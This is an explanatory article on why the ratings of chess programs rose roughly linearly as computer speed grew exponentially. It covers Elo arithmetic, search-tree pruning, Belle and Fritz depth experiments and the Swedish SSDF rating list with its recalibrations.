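# The linear rise of computer chess ratings and its link to computer speed

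## What a chess rating measures and how a program uses speed

Chess programs have played against people and one another since the late 1950s, and their results show how quickly they improved. Until the late 2010s, the ratings of the best programs rose roughly linearly, while the speed of the computers they ran on grew exponentially. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts the average gain between 1957 and 2019 at 37.6 rating points a year. Over the same period, it puts growth in the computing power that programs used at 38% a year, or a factor of about a hundred million in total. To see how exponential growth in speed could produce a linear rise in ratings, one has to know what a rating point is and what a program does with extra speed.

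### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, an American physics professor, worked out the rating system for the United States Chess Federation from 1959 on, and FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, defined so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

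expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score 64 points in 100 games.

| Rating lead D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 800 | 0.01 | 99% |

The official conversion table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) lists 92% for a lead of 400. This differs slightly from the result of the formula above because Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, calculated the table from the normal distribution, or bell curve, while the formula uses a similar curve that is easier to compute.

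An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is usually higher than the chance of winning. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, studied 7.7 million tournament games. When a player rated 2500 had White against one rated 2300, White won 69.3% of the games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for a score of 78%. The formula gives 76%, but it leaves out White's small advantage, which is worth about 36 rating points at that level and 19 among players averaging 1800. Draws also become more common as players get stronger, rising from 22% of games at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400.

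The formula also gives the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's, which is 10^(D/400). A lead of 200 points means a ratio of 3.16 to 1, and a lead of 400 means 10 to 1, which is 3.16 times 3.16. Adding rating points therefore multiplies the ratio, which matters in arguments over whether Elo is the right scale for progress. Elo used 200 points as a landmark partly because American players already sorted themselves into classes 200 points wide, and he wanted a one-class lead to mean a score of about 75%. The formula gives 75.97%, according to the seminar notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). An exact 75% would need a lead of about 191 points.

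After an event, the federation subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant called K, and adds the result to the old rating. FIDE sets K at 20 for most established players below 2400. Against an opponent rated 200 points higher, such a player has an expected score of 0.24, so the player gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, for a win and loses about 5 for a loss. Over many games, these corrections push ratings towards the values at which expected and actual scores match.

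### Rating pools, and a scale without a zero

The formula's only information about the two players is D, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in the world would leave every prediction the same. Elo compared the scale to those for earthquakes and loudness, which also lack a fixed point like the freezing of water. He noted that the system inherited the number 2000 for a strong club player from tradition, and wrote, "Other numbers could have been used." ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* makes the same point about the American federation's choice of 1500 for an average club player. Because only the gap between ratings has meaning, a rating of 2000 is not "twice" a rating of 1000.

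Even the gap between two ratings has a direct meaning only within one rating pool, a set of players linked by games with one another. Two players need not have met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. If two groups share few or no such links, their ratings can drift apart without anyone in either group noticing. Chess.com ratings, for instance, run more than 200 points above FIDE's, according to the University at Buffalo notes. FIDE also changed its own scale on 1 March 2024, when it compressed the lower part of its list after an analysis showed that results there no longer matched the predictions. Players rated 1000 moved to 1400 and those rated 1500 moved to 1700 without any change in how well they played, while ratings above 2000 stayed the same.

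AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page by a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest recorded rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The upper figure comes from FIDE's list and is reliable, but the lower one is a loose convention. The Buffalo notes suggest 600 for an adult beginner, and FIDE now publishes no rating under 1400. A good club player is rated near 2000, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and only 13 people had passed 2800 by the time of the Buffalo notes. Taken literally, the formula gives the 800-rated beginner one point in about 160,000 games against Carlsen. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the scale is built from many comparisons between players with similar ratings.

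The pool problem is worse for programs. To get a rating on the human scale, a program has to play rated humans and lose some of the games, since a perfect score sets only a lower limit on the gap. Thompson and colleagues used games between programs and people for the years up to 2006. For later years they used the World Computer Chess Championship, in which programs play only each other. Rating lists for programs, such as the SSDF list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, are also separate pools. Thompson and colleagues put the program Stockfish at 3547 in July 2021, 665 points above Carlsen's 2882. That lead is a fair indication that Stockfish would win nearly every game, but a poor guide to the exact margin. The yearly gain of 37.6 points also spans both sets of games, so it depends partly on how well they fit together, though the slope within either set does not.

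### How a program chooses a move

A chess-playing program, or engine, must pick a move, usually within a few minutes. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described the classical method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), seven years before any program played a full game. Chess has no hidden information and no chance, so in principle an engine could follow every line of play to the end and work backwards to the best move. Shannon calculated that, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves for each side in a game, there are about 10^120 possible continuations from the starting position. A machine checking a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move.

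The engine avoids this problem by looking ahead a limited distance and giving each position it reaches there a number that estimates how good it is for White. Shannon's example scores each side and subtracts Black's total from White's. A side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each of certain pawn weaknesses, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White is a rook ahead and a pawn behind, with five more legal moves than Black and no other difference, the position scores 5 − 1 + 0.5 = +4.5. Later engines used the same principle, with many more terms tuned on large numbers of games.

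The positions a program examines form a tree, in which each position is a node and each legal move is a branch to another node. Chess players often use "move" for a turn by each side, so programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. The branching factor is the factor by which the number of nodes grows with each additional ply.

Shannon drew a small tree to show how a program can choose a move by working backward from the values of the end positions. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so two plies lead to nine end positions. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest value among its three replies. Those values are +1 for the first move, −7 for the second and −6 for the third, so White should play the first. In a deeper tree, the engine repeats this step from the end positions back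 to the position on the board, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

Such estimates go badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen, White appears to be nine points ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next ply. So Shannon wanted to evaluate only quiet positions, and engines follow captures and checks some way beyond their nominal depth. Any threat past the end of the search causes the same problem on a larger scale. A deeper search replaces an estimate with the actual consequences of the moves, or at least with an estimate made closer to them.

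A faster computer lets an engine examine more nodes in the time it has for a move. Programmers can use the extra computing power to search deeper or to evaluate each position more carefully. Most engines balance the two, but early programmers used faster machines mainly to search deeper.

### The price of one more ply

If each side always had ten possible moves, as Thompson and colleagues suppose for illustration, looking four plies ahead would mean evaluating 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 positions. Looking six plies ahead would mean evaluating a million, a hundred times as many. Chess positions typically allow about 30 moves, so the number grows much faster. Shannon estimated about a billion positions after three moves by each side (six plies). At one position per microsecond, which he thought very optimistic, the engine would spend over 16 minutes on every move and still play weakly.

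Alpha-beta pruning lets an engine skip much of the tree and still choose the same move as a full search. In Shannon's small example, suppose the engine has found that White's first option is worth +1. It turns to the second option, and the first Black reply it tries leads to −7. This reply already makes the second option worse for White than the first, and the other two replies can't make it better because Black would choose them only if they were worse for White. The engine therefore drops the option without evaluating them. If the same happens with the third option, the search needs five evaluations instead of nine.

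The saving depends on luck, or rather on order. Had the engine begun with the option worth −7, then taken the one worth −6 and left +1 for last, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions. The Chess Programming Wiki credits Michael Levin with stating both limits in 1961. With b moves in every position and a depth of n plies, the worst case is b^n end positions, the same as with no pruning at all. If the engine always tries the best move first, and n is even, the number falls to 2 × b^(n/2) − 1. For 30 moves per position this gives:

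| Depth in plies | End positions, no pruning | End positions, best move always first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 48.6 million |

At a million positions per second, the ten-ply search takes almost 19 years without pruning and 49 seconds with it. But the numbers in the right-hand column still multiply by about 30 for every two plies. On average, each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, the square root of 30, although the increase is uneven (going from four plies to five multiplies the work by more than 15, and from five to six by only about 2). Perfect pruning roughly doubles the depth an engine can reach in a given time, but the next ply still takes several times as much work as everything before it.

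Real engines cannot identify the best move in advance, but they can guess well. Nearly all of them search to one ply, then start again and search to two, then three, using each round's results to decide which moves to try first in the next. If every round takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the time of the last. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, estimates that pruning with well-ordered moves reduces chess's 30 to 40 legal moves to an effective branching factor of about 6. He explains that engines save more time by storing positions that they may reach again through a different order of moves, and by searching unpromising moves less deeply. Searching those moves less deeply occasionally risks missing the best move. Each of these methods lowers the factor by which the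 number of nodes grows, which saves a great deal of work at high depth, but that factor stays roughly constant from one round to the next.

### Linear, exponential and logarithmic growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, so its graph against time is a straight line. At 37.6 points a year, a program's rating rises by 376 points in ten years and 752 in twenty.

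A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. Computing power that grows by 38% a year is 25 times as large after ten years and more than 600 times as large after twenty. Each decade multiplies the power by 25, so the second adds 25 times as much as the first. The number of nodes in a search tree also grows exponentially with the tree's depth in plies.

Logarithmic growth is the inverse of exponential growth. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number, so the logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3. Each time the number is multiplied by ten, its logarithm goes up by one. A quantity that grows logarithmically with an input therefore gains a fixed amount each time the input is multiplied by a fixed factor. If the input grows exponentially over time, the quantity grows linearly.

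Search depth grows with the logarithm of speed. With an effective branching factor of 6, an engine needs 6 times the speed to look one ply further in the same time, 36 times for two plies and 216 times for three. Doubling the speed adds about 0.4 ply, whether the engine starts from a thousand nodes per second or a million. The hundred-million-fold growth in computing power that Thompson and colleagues recorded would by itself have added only about ten plies. Explaining the logarithmic link between computing power and rating also requires knowing how many Elo points each further ply is worth, which cannot be calculated from the branching factor.

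## The 1970s and early 1980s: each doubling of speed adds a similar number of points

In 1978 two computer scientists, working separately, tried to measure how many rating points a given amount of computing power would add. James Gillogly, who had written a program called TECH at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted playing strength against the logarithm of computing power and called the result a "technology curve". Monroe Newborn of McGill University took programs that had already played in tournaments and compared their ratings with the number of positions each examined in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, knew of no earlier attempts.

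Newborn concluded that a brute-force program gains about 100 rating points each time its speed doubles. Such a program looks at all the moves to a certain depth instead of picking out a few promising ones as a human player does.

However, the programs in Newborn's comparison differed in more than speed. A team with a fast machine might also have written a better evaluation function, and the rule would then attribute to speed some points that came from better programming. Isolating the effect of speed required keeping the program fixed and varying only how far it looked ahead.

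### Belle plays itself

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, did this with a machine called Belle. (He is not the Thompson of the 2022 study by Thompson, Ge and Manso.) He and Joe Condon developed Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977, and by 1980 it had special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Newborn later wrote that Thompson ran two experiments in the late 1970s. Thompson published one in 1982 and the other, with Condon, in 1983.

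In the 1982 experiment, versions of Belle that searched from three to eight plies deep played five 20-game matches. The two versions in each match were identical except that one searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version.

Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap D gives

D = 400 × log10(winner's score / loser's score)

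A result of 16 to 4 is a ratio of 4, whose logarithm is 0.602, so the gap is about 241 points. A result of 14.5 to 5.5 is a ratio of 2.64, whose logarithm is 0.421, so the gap is about 168 points. According to Heinz, the gain over all five matches averaged 246 points per ply. The three deeper matches must therefore have averaged about 274 points, so the benefit of an extra ply showed no sign of shrinking.

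In the 1983 experiment, versions of Belle searching from four to nine plies each played every other version, again over 20 games. The six versions played 300 games in all, and each version's rating was based on 100 games against five opponents. The gain now averaged 217 points per ply, or nearly 1,100 points between the four-ply and nine-ply versions, but this time it was uneven. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) takes the details from a 1991 book by Newborn and David Levy, an international master who wrote widely on computer chess. By that account, each extra ply added around 200 points while Belle's rating was between 1400 and 2000, and less above 2000, a level Belle reached at about seven plies.

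### What twenty games can establish

Heinz worked out how far such results can be trusted. If a player scores a share w of the points in n games, the standard error of that share is

s = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

and the true share lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one with 95% confidence. For 16 points out of 20, w is 0.8 and s is 0.089, so the true share could be anything from 62.5% to 97.5%. In Elo terms, the gap of 241 points could really be 89 or 636. For 14.5 out of 20, the range runs from about 20 points to about 430. The formula is rough for so few games. It understates the range when one side has four points or fewer, and it overstates it when many games end in draws. But no refinement would make 241 and 168 into two distinguishable numbers.

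Measuring a rating gap takes more games than intuition suggests. Arsenault (1999), in *Suggested chess experiment*, proposed Thompson's design anew to a chess newsgroup and guessed that 16 games per match would be enough for 95% confidence. Heinz replied that it takes about 500 games to measure a gap of 70 points, and about 1,000 for a gap of 40 or 50. Even a score of 70% to 75% over 20 games barely establishes that the winner is the stronger player.

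The Belle matches show beyond reasonable doubt that searching deeper helps a great deal, since the deeper version won again and again. They give only a rough estimate of the average gain per ply. They reveal very little about whether that gain is constant or slowly falls, because that depends on the differences between match results, which are noisier than the results themselves.

### From plies to doublings

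Newborn counted in doublings of speed and Thompson in plies, but the branching factor converts one into the other. Condon and Thompson took it as 5.5, meaning that Belle needed 5.5 times the speed to search one ply deeper in the same time. An extra ply therefore requires log2(5.5), or about 2.46, doublings. At 100 points per doubling, a ply should add about 250 points.

That matches the average from the 1982 experiment to the nearest point. The exact match is luck, since the error ranges span hundreds of points, but the rough agreement still gives the figure some support because the two methods have different weaknesses. Newborn's rule came from tournament games against varied opponents, and it doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of programming quality. Thompson's matches hold the programming fixed, but they are open to self-play inflation, the tendency of matches between versions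 of one engine to show larger Elo gaps than matches against a varied field. Searching one ply deeper may help more against an opponent that evaluates every position in the same way and differs only in search depth. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech chess project at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues raised this doubt in 1990, and Heinz considered it unresolved ten years later.

Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own engines. The table gives the averages that Heinz collected. Where the experimenters measured points per ply, the last column converts them using Belle's branching factor of 5.5, which only approximates the branching factors of the other programs.

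| Published | Program | Games per match | Average gain | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 20 | 246 per ply | 100 |
| 1983 | Belle | 20 | 217 per ply | 88 |
| 1988 | TechMate | 32 or more | 156 per doubling | 156 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 16 | 195 per ply | 79 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 16 | 232 per ply | 94 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 50 | 109 per doubling | 109 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 20 | 228 per ply | 93 |
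| 1997 | The Turk | 80 | 200 per ply | 81 |

TechMate played 6,882 games against itself on two Atari home computers with varying thinking times, while Zugzwang ran on a parallel machine. Peter Mysliwietz varied Zugzwang's speed by changing the number of processors, through nine successive doublings. Heinz's text in the Arsenault thread gives a 95% range of 76 to 143 points for Zugzwang's true gain. Most of the averages fall between 80 and 110 points per doubling, and no single match in the table is precise enough to show which program gained more from speed than another.

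Gillogly's own program, TECH, gained much more. In a newsgroup message headed *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, Gillogly (1981) recalled that TECH improved by 80 points when its time for 50 moves rose from 120 minutes to 150, and by another 80 when it rose to 180. The increase from 120 minutes to 180 is only 0.58 of a doubling, so TECH gained at a rate of about 270 points per doubling. TECH was a weak player, in the American class between 1200 and 1400, where searching a little deeper stops a program from giving pieces away. Gillogly expected the gain to level off a few rating classes higher.

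### Why exponential speed gives a straight line

If Newborn's rule holds, the straight line in the rating record follows from it in a few steps. Let R be a program's rating and C the speed of its computer. A gain of b points for every doubling means

R = a + b × log2(C)

where a is a constant that depends on the program. Suppose that speed doubles every T years, starting from C0. After t years it has doubled t/T times, so

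C = C0 × 2^(t/T)

Taking the logarithm to base 2 turns the product into a sum and brings down the exponent:

log2(C) = log2(C0) + t/T

Putting this into the equation for the rating gives

R = a + b × log2(C0) + (b/T) × t

Everything before the last term is constant, so the rating rises in a straight line, by b/T points a year. With b = 100 and T = 2 years, that is 50 points a year. Every ten years, speed doubles five times, a 32-fold increase, and the rating rises by 500 points.

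The equation for R has two steps, and the step from speed to depth is the more secure one. It is mostly arithmetic as long as the branching factor stays constant, and programmers could also check it by timing their searches. Belle needed 5.5 times the speed to search one more ply, TECH needed 25 times the speed for two more (a factor of 5 for each), and Levy and Newborn used a factor of 6 as a general estimate.

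The link between search depth and rating is an observation about chess and chess programs. The rules of chess don't imply that looking nine plies ahead instead of eight should add as many points as looking five ahead instead of four. There is some reason to expect this, since in both cases one player sees a ply further and can set traps the other can't see. But the pattern can't continue forever, because a program that searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly and gain nothing from further plies.

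The value of b also varies between programs. It equals the points gained per ply divided by log2 of the branching factor. A program that gains 200 points per ply at a branching factor of 6 gains 77 points from each doubling of speed. If better pruning reduced the branching factor to 4 and a ply kept its value, the same program would gain 100. In a 1990s newsgroup thread that Uski started, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, warned that any such curve describes only one program, and that changes to the program "blow the curve away".

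### What the rule leaves for better programs

Grace puts the historical gain at around 50 points a year over four decades. If faster hardware alone had added 50 points a year, it would account for the whole gain. Programmers would then have contributed nothing since the 1970s, even though they spent those years improving their evaluation functions and inventing ways to prune the search tree.

The difficulty is greater in the longer record that Thompson, Ge and Manso compiled. Computing power grew by 38% a year, doubling every 2.15 years, so a gain of 100 points per doubling would have added about 47 points a year. The actual gain was 37.6. Even if programs had never improved, each doubling between 1957 and 2019 would have added at most 81 points on average, and any improvement in the programs lowers that figure. Newborn's figure was a reasonable measurement of the programs of the 1970s, but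 it is too high to be the average for the whole period.

Levy and Newborn nevertheless found that the history of the best programs supported a constant gain. They reported that between 1978 and 1989, the top rating rose 200 points for each additional ply that faster hardware made possible. If each ply requires six times the speed, that is 77 points per doubling, or 39 a year if speed doubles every two years.

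Grace objects that this calculation attributes the entire rise to hardware, which "would require roughly zero software progress between 1978 and 1989". She finds that implausible, and cites a later comparison on equal hardware in which the 2006 engine Rybka 1.1 rated about 200 points below its successor Rybka 4.1. She also points out that the best programs were already above 2000 for most of the period, and Thompson's matches suggest a gain of less than 200 points per ply at that level.

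Her objection is strong. Levy and Newborn compared two quantities that both rose over time, and programmers' growing skill would produce the same pattern. Better pruning also lets a program search deeper on the same machine, so search depth does not measure hardware alone. Levy and Newborn's 200 points per ply is best read as an upper limit on what hardware contributed.

Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile produced some direct evidence that programming mattered. They made a simplified version of their chess machine Hitech, called Lotech, which evaluated material, central placement of pieces and pawn structure, but not king safety or other specialised knowledge. Then they had versions of both play one another at depths from four to nine plies. Hyatt posted the full table of results in the Arsenault thread. At nine plies each, Hitech beat Lotech by 13.5 to 2.5. Nine-ply Lotech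 beat six-ply Hitech by only 9.5 to 6.5.

By that comparison, the missing knowledge was worth nearly three plies. A machine with Belle's branching factor would have to be 166 times as fast to make up three plies by speed alone. That is more than seven doublings, or about 15 years of progress at one doubling every two years. The estimate is loose. Each pairing lasted only 16 games, and Andreas Junghanns, who studied the same question at the University of Alberta, wrote in the Uski thread that he would draw no conclusions from them, partly because one crucial result was an estimate. The comparison also fixes depth instead of time, so it doesn't count the extra time that a richer evaluation normally takes to compute. Still, almost all of the effect would have to be spurious for programming to have added nothing.

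### Whether the gain shrinks with depth

In their 1983 chapter, Condon and Thompson wrote that Newborn's rule held from four to six plies, the depths of the programs Newborn had observed, but that ratings grew more slowly than predicted at greater depths. Regan places the slowdown in their data beyond seven plies. Heinz sees a slight hint of it from six plies onwards but stresses that it is not statistically significant.

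Even a slow decline in the points gained per doubling would greatly change the long-run forecast. In the Uski thread, the programmer John Stanback supposed that a program rated 2200 gains 70 points from its next doubling of speed, and that each later doubling brings 10% less than the one before. The gains are then 70, 63, 57 and so on. Their total never exceeds 700, so the program's rating would approach 2900 but never pass it. At a constant 70 points per doubling, it would reach 2900 after ten doublings and keep rising.

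Thompson also made a forecast in the early 1980s. In a 2005 oral history, he recalled that Belle searched eight full plies and was probably rated 2300, and that doubling the speed then added a hundred points. He had estimated from rough calculations, which he called "really fake-y", that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class and could compete for the title, though it might not win.

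Thompson had already assumed a large decline in the points gained from each extra ply. The highest rating any human had reached at the time was Bobby Fischer's 2785, about 485 points above Belle. At 250 points per ply, two more plies would have closed that gap. Thompson allowed four or five, which implies an average of only 100 to 120 points for each. He was nearly right, as a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan discusses, shows IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 13 plies.

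Specialists who wrote much closer to the event made less accurate predictions. Berliner and his colleagues concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future. That same year, Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, who were building the predecessor of Deep Blue, projected that a program searching 14 or 15 plies with extensions would be rated 3400. Regan judged that Deep Blue's strength fell between these two predictions.

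Newborn wanted to study deep searches without playing thousands of games. In 1985 he reasoned that an extra ply can only help if it changes the program's choice of move, so he had Belle search 447 positions to a depth of 11 plies and recorded how often each new ply produced a new best move. The results closely matched those of Thompson's matches. In 1997 he and Hyatt repeated the test with Crafty, searching 347 positions to 14 plies. Between nine plies and 14, each new ply still changed Crafty's choice of move in about 15% to 17% of the positions, and the rate hardly fell. Heinz got the same result with his own program, DarkThought, and later extended the search to 16 plies, where the rate remained near 15%.

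These tests count how often a deeper search changes the program's choice of move, but they don't measure how much better the new move is. At four plies the new move may save a piece, while at 14 it may be only slightly better than a move that was already good. The tests would point to a constant gain per ply if every change were worth the same, but measuring what the changes are worth requires playing games.

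In 2000, Heinz therefore repeated Thompson's design with enough games. He used Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, at depths of five to 12 plies. To check the set-up, he first had two identical eight-ply versions play 2,500 games. White scored 51.4%, so neither the openings nor the software favoured one side by much. He then ran seven matches of between 1,050 and 3,000 games.

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Elo gain |
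|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

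The gain from an extra ply falls by half, from 169 points for the seventh ply to 84 for the twelfth. For this number of games, Heinz's formula gives ranges of about 155 to 183 points for the seventh ply and about 63 to 106 for the twelfth, so the decline is real. At greater depths, the deeper-searching side lost about as often but won less, because games it would have won at six or seven plies ended in draws.

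Comparing these figures with Belle's requires care. A ply in Fritz is a round of its normal search, which cuts unpromising lines short and extends forcing ones, so it takes a different amount of work and adds a different amount of strength. Heinz also tested only one program, and he could not show that the gain fell at every step. But the decline within Fritz doesn't depend on any comparison with Belle. For the gain per doubling to stay constant while the gain per ply halved, the twelfth ply would have to require only half as many doublings as the seventh, and a roughly steady branching factor rules that out. If speed kept doubling every two years, the yearly gain from hardware would therefore halve as well, and the rating line could stay straight only if better programs made up the difference.

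## 1984 to 1996: yearly rating lists and the straight line

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated the best programs by the same method every year from 1984 until it discontinued its list at the end of 2023. These ratings make it possible to check whether the line stayed straight.

### How the Swedish list works

The association's members played programs against one another at home, and the list's manager phoned them every few weeks to collect results and plan new matches. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played over 40,000 games, 5,770 of them by one person. Automatic testing of PC programs began only in November 1994, and dedicated chess computers still needed someone to enter the moves. The association accepted no results from people with a commercial interest in computer chess.

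The notes to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* give the time control as 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour, or about three minutes a move. A normal match lasts 20 games, and each program meets many opponents. Some of these are old programs, because a programmer can tune an opening library to beat current competitors but seldom has access to the old machines that members have kept. The association regards matches between programs more than 400 points apart as meaningless, so it compared programs of the 1990s with the first machines on the list only through a chain of programs in between.

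Each rating comes with a 95% margin of error. The program Genius 3.0, running on a 90 MHz Pentium PC, entered the list with a rating of 2440 and a range of 2391 to 2494. On a list of 60 machines, about three should have true ratings outside their ranges, but nobody can tell which ones.

### Hardware arrives in steps

The first leaders were dedicated chess computers, which combined a processor and a program in one box. PCs took over in the early 1990s, and the association then tested new programs on a standard machine that it replaced every few years. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) lists six such machines: a Pentium at 90 MHz, a Pentium MMX at 200 MHz, an AMD K6-2 at 450 MHz, an Athlon at 1,200 MHz, a four-core Intel Q6600 at 2,400 MHz and an eight-core Ryzen at 3,600 MHz. The year-end leaders ran on the Athlon from 2001 to 2007 and on the Q6600 from 2008 to 2016.

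The table shows most of the year-end leaders up to 1996. No leader is on record for 1994. The last column gives each machine's rating in a much later edition, *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019).

| Year-end | Leader | Processor | Rating | February 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 | 1636 |
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 68000, 12 MHz | 1827 | 1830 |
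| 1988 | Mephisto MM 4 Turbo Kit | 6502, 16 MHz | 1993 | 1997 |
| 1989 | Mephisto Portorose | 68020, 12 MHz | 2027 | 2031 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2138 | 2142 |
| 1991 | Mephisto Vancouver | 68030, 36 MHz | 2127 | 2130 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 486, 50–66 MHz | 2235 | 2237 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2306 | 2307 |
| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2337 | 2340 |

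From 1984 to 1996 the top rating rose by 706 points, or 59 a year. Between 1989 and 1990 the leading program, Portorose, did not change, but it gained 111 points by moving to a newer processor with three times the clock speed. Between 1995 and 1996 a better program on the same machine added 31 points.

Testers ran many programs on two successive machines, so the list shows how much faster hardware raised ratings. Five programs in the 2019 edition played on both the 90 MHz and the 200 MHz Pentium: Rebel 8, Rebel 9, Hiarcs 6, Genius 5 and MChess Pro 6. They gained between 62 and 96 points on the faster machine, and 80 on average. Clock speed had grown by a factor of 2.2, or 1.15 doublings, so each doubling added about 69 points. The association's own rule was about 70 points per doubling. It first arrived at that figure around 1985 with machines like Novag's Constellation, and found the same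 value ten years later with far stronger PC programs. That is well below Newborn's 100, but it did not decline over those ten years.

Between hardware changes, the top of the list rises more slowly. Thoralf Karlsson, the association's chairman, reported in *fritz tops the computer lists again* (July 2002) that several programs had become 50 to 100 points stronger on the same hardware in almost three years. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, found hardware leaps of about 80 points roughly every two years in the previous several years of the list. A year-by-year graph of the leaders therefore partly reflects when Swedish hobbyists bought new computers, and only its slope over many years is a useful measure of progress.

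### The recalibration of 2000

The association calibrated its list to human ratings using tournament games between computers and Swedish players. From 1991 on, it based the calibration on 337 such games played from 1987 to 1991, and the level of the list became less and less believable. In December 1999 the program Chess Tiger was rated 2696. In *Chess Tiger*, a post to an online computer chess forum, Laight (1999) pointed out that only 11 people in the world had a higher rating and asked whether the program's rating could be right.

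In August 2000 Karlsson announced that recent games between computers and rated humans indicated that the association's ratings were about 100 points too high, and he lowered them all by that amount. This evidence was thin too. Sonas counts about 100 games from 1997 to 2000, against opponents whose average rating was below 2400, and Karlsson had to make assumptions about the effect of different hardware.

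All the ratings in the table, including the early ones, are on the new scale of 2000. The newsgroup guide *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ* (Pribut, 1995) reproduced the list of 14 April 1995, which gives 1926 for the Mephisto Amsterdam, 2234 for the Vancouver and 2342 for Genius 2.0. Their ratings in the table are 99, 107 and 107 points lower. The Super Constellation is missing from the 1995 extract, but its rating of 1631 in the table is within five points of its rating in the 2019 edition.

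A series pieced together from ratings printed in old magazines would rise by only about 44 points a year instead of 59, because the SSDF lowered its ratings several times. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records reductions of 72 points in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and about 70 in 1989. With the 100-point reduction in 2000, they total more than 280. The Super Constellation would have stood above 1900 on the 1984 scale, and Rebel 8 at about 2437 on the 1996 scale.

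Subtracting 100 from every rating moves the line down without changing its slope, but the slope may also have been wrong. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a forum post of May 2000, Ratko Tomic argued that the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. The programs shared strengths, such as short-range tactics, and weaknesses in strategy. A program that was slightly better at those shared strengths therefore won more points against other programs than it would have against people. Berliner suspected a similar inflation from self-play in Belle's matches, and on the SSDF list it could build up along the chain from one generation of programs to the next.

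Karlsson named such a "spreading effect" as one possible cause. He also suggested that people had learned to play against computers and that Swedish ratings differed from international ones, but he did not claim to know which mattered most. Only a rough limit on the spreading effect is possible. Between 1989 and 1998 the leader gained 433 points, or about 48 a year. If spreading over those years caused the whole 100-point error, the gain measured against humans was about 37 points a year.

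### The points before 1984

No yearly rating list exists for the first 25 years of computer chess, and most graphs of the period are based on a few charts. L. Stephen Coles, who wrote about computer chess for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, drew one in 1994 and calculated from it that ratings had risen roughly 40 points a year since 1960. The chart in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957, presumably the Bernstein program, the first that could play a complete game.

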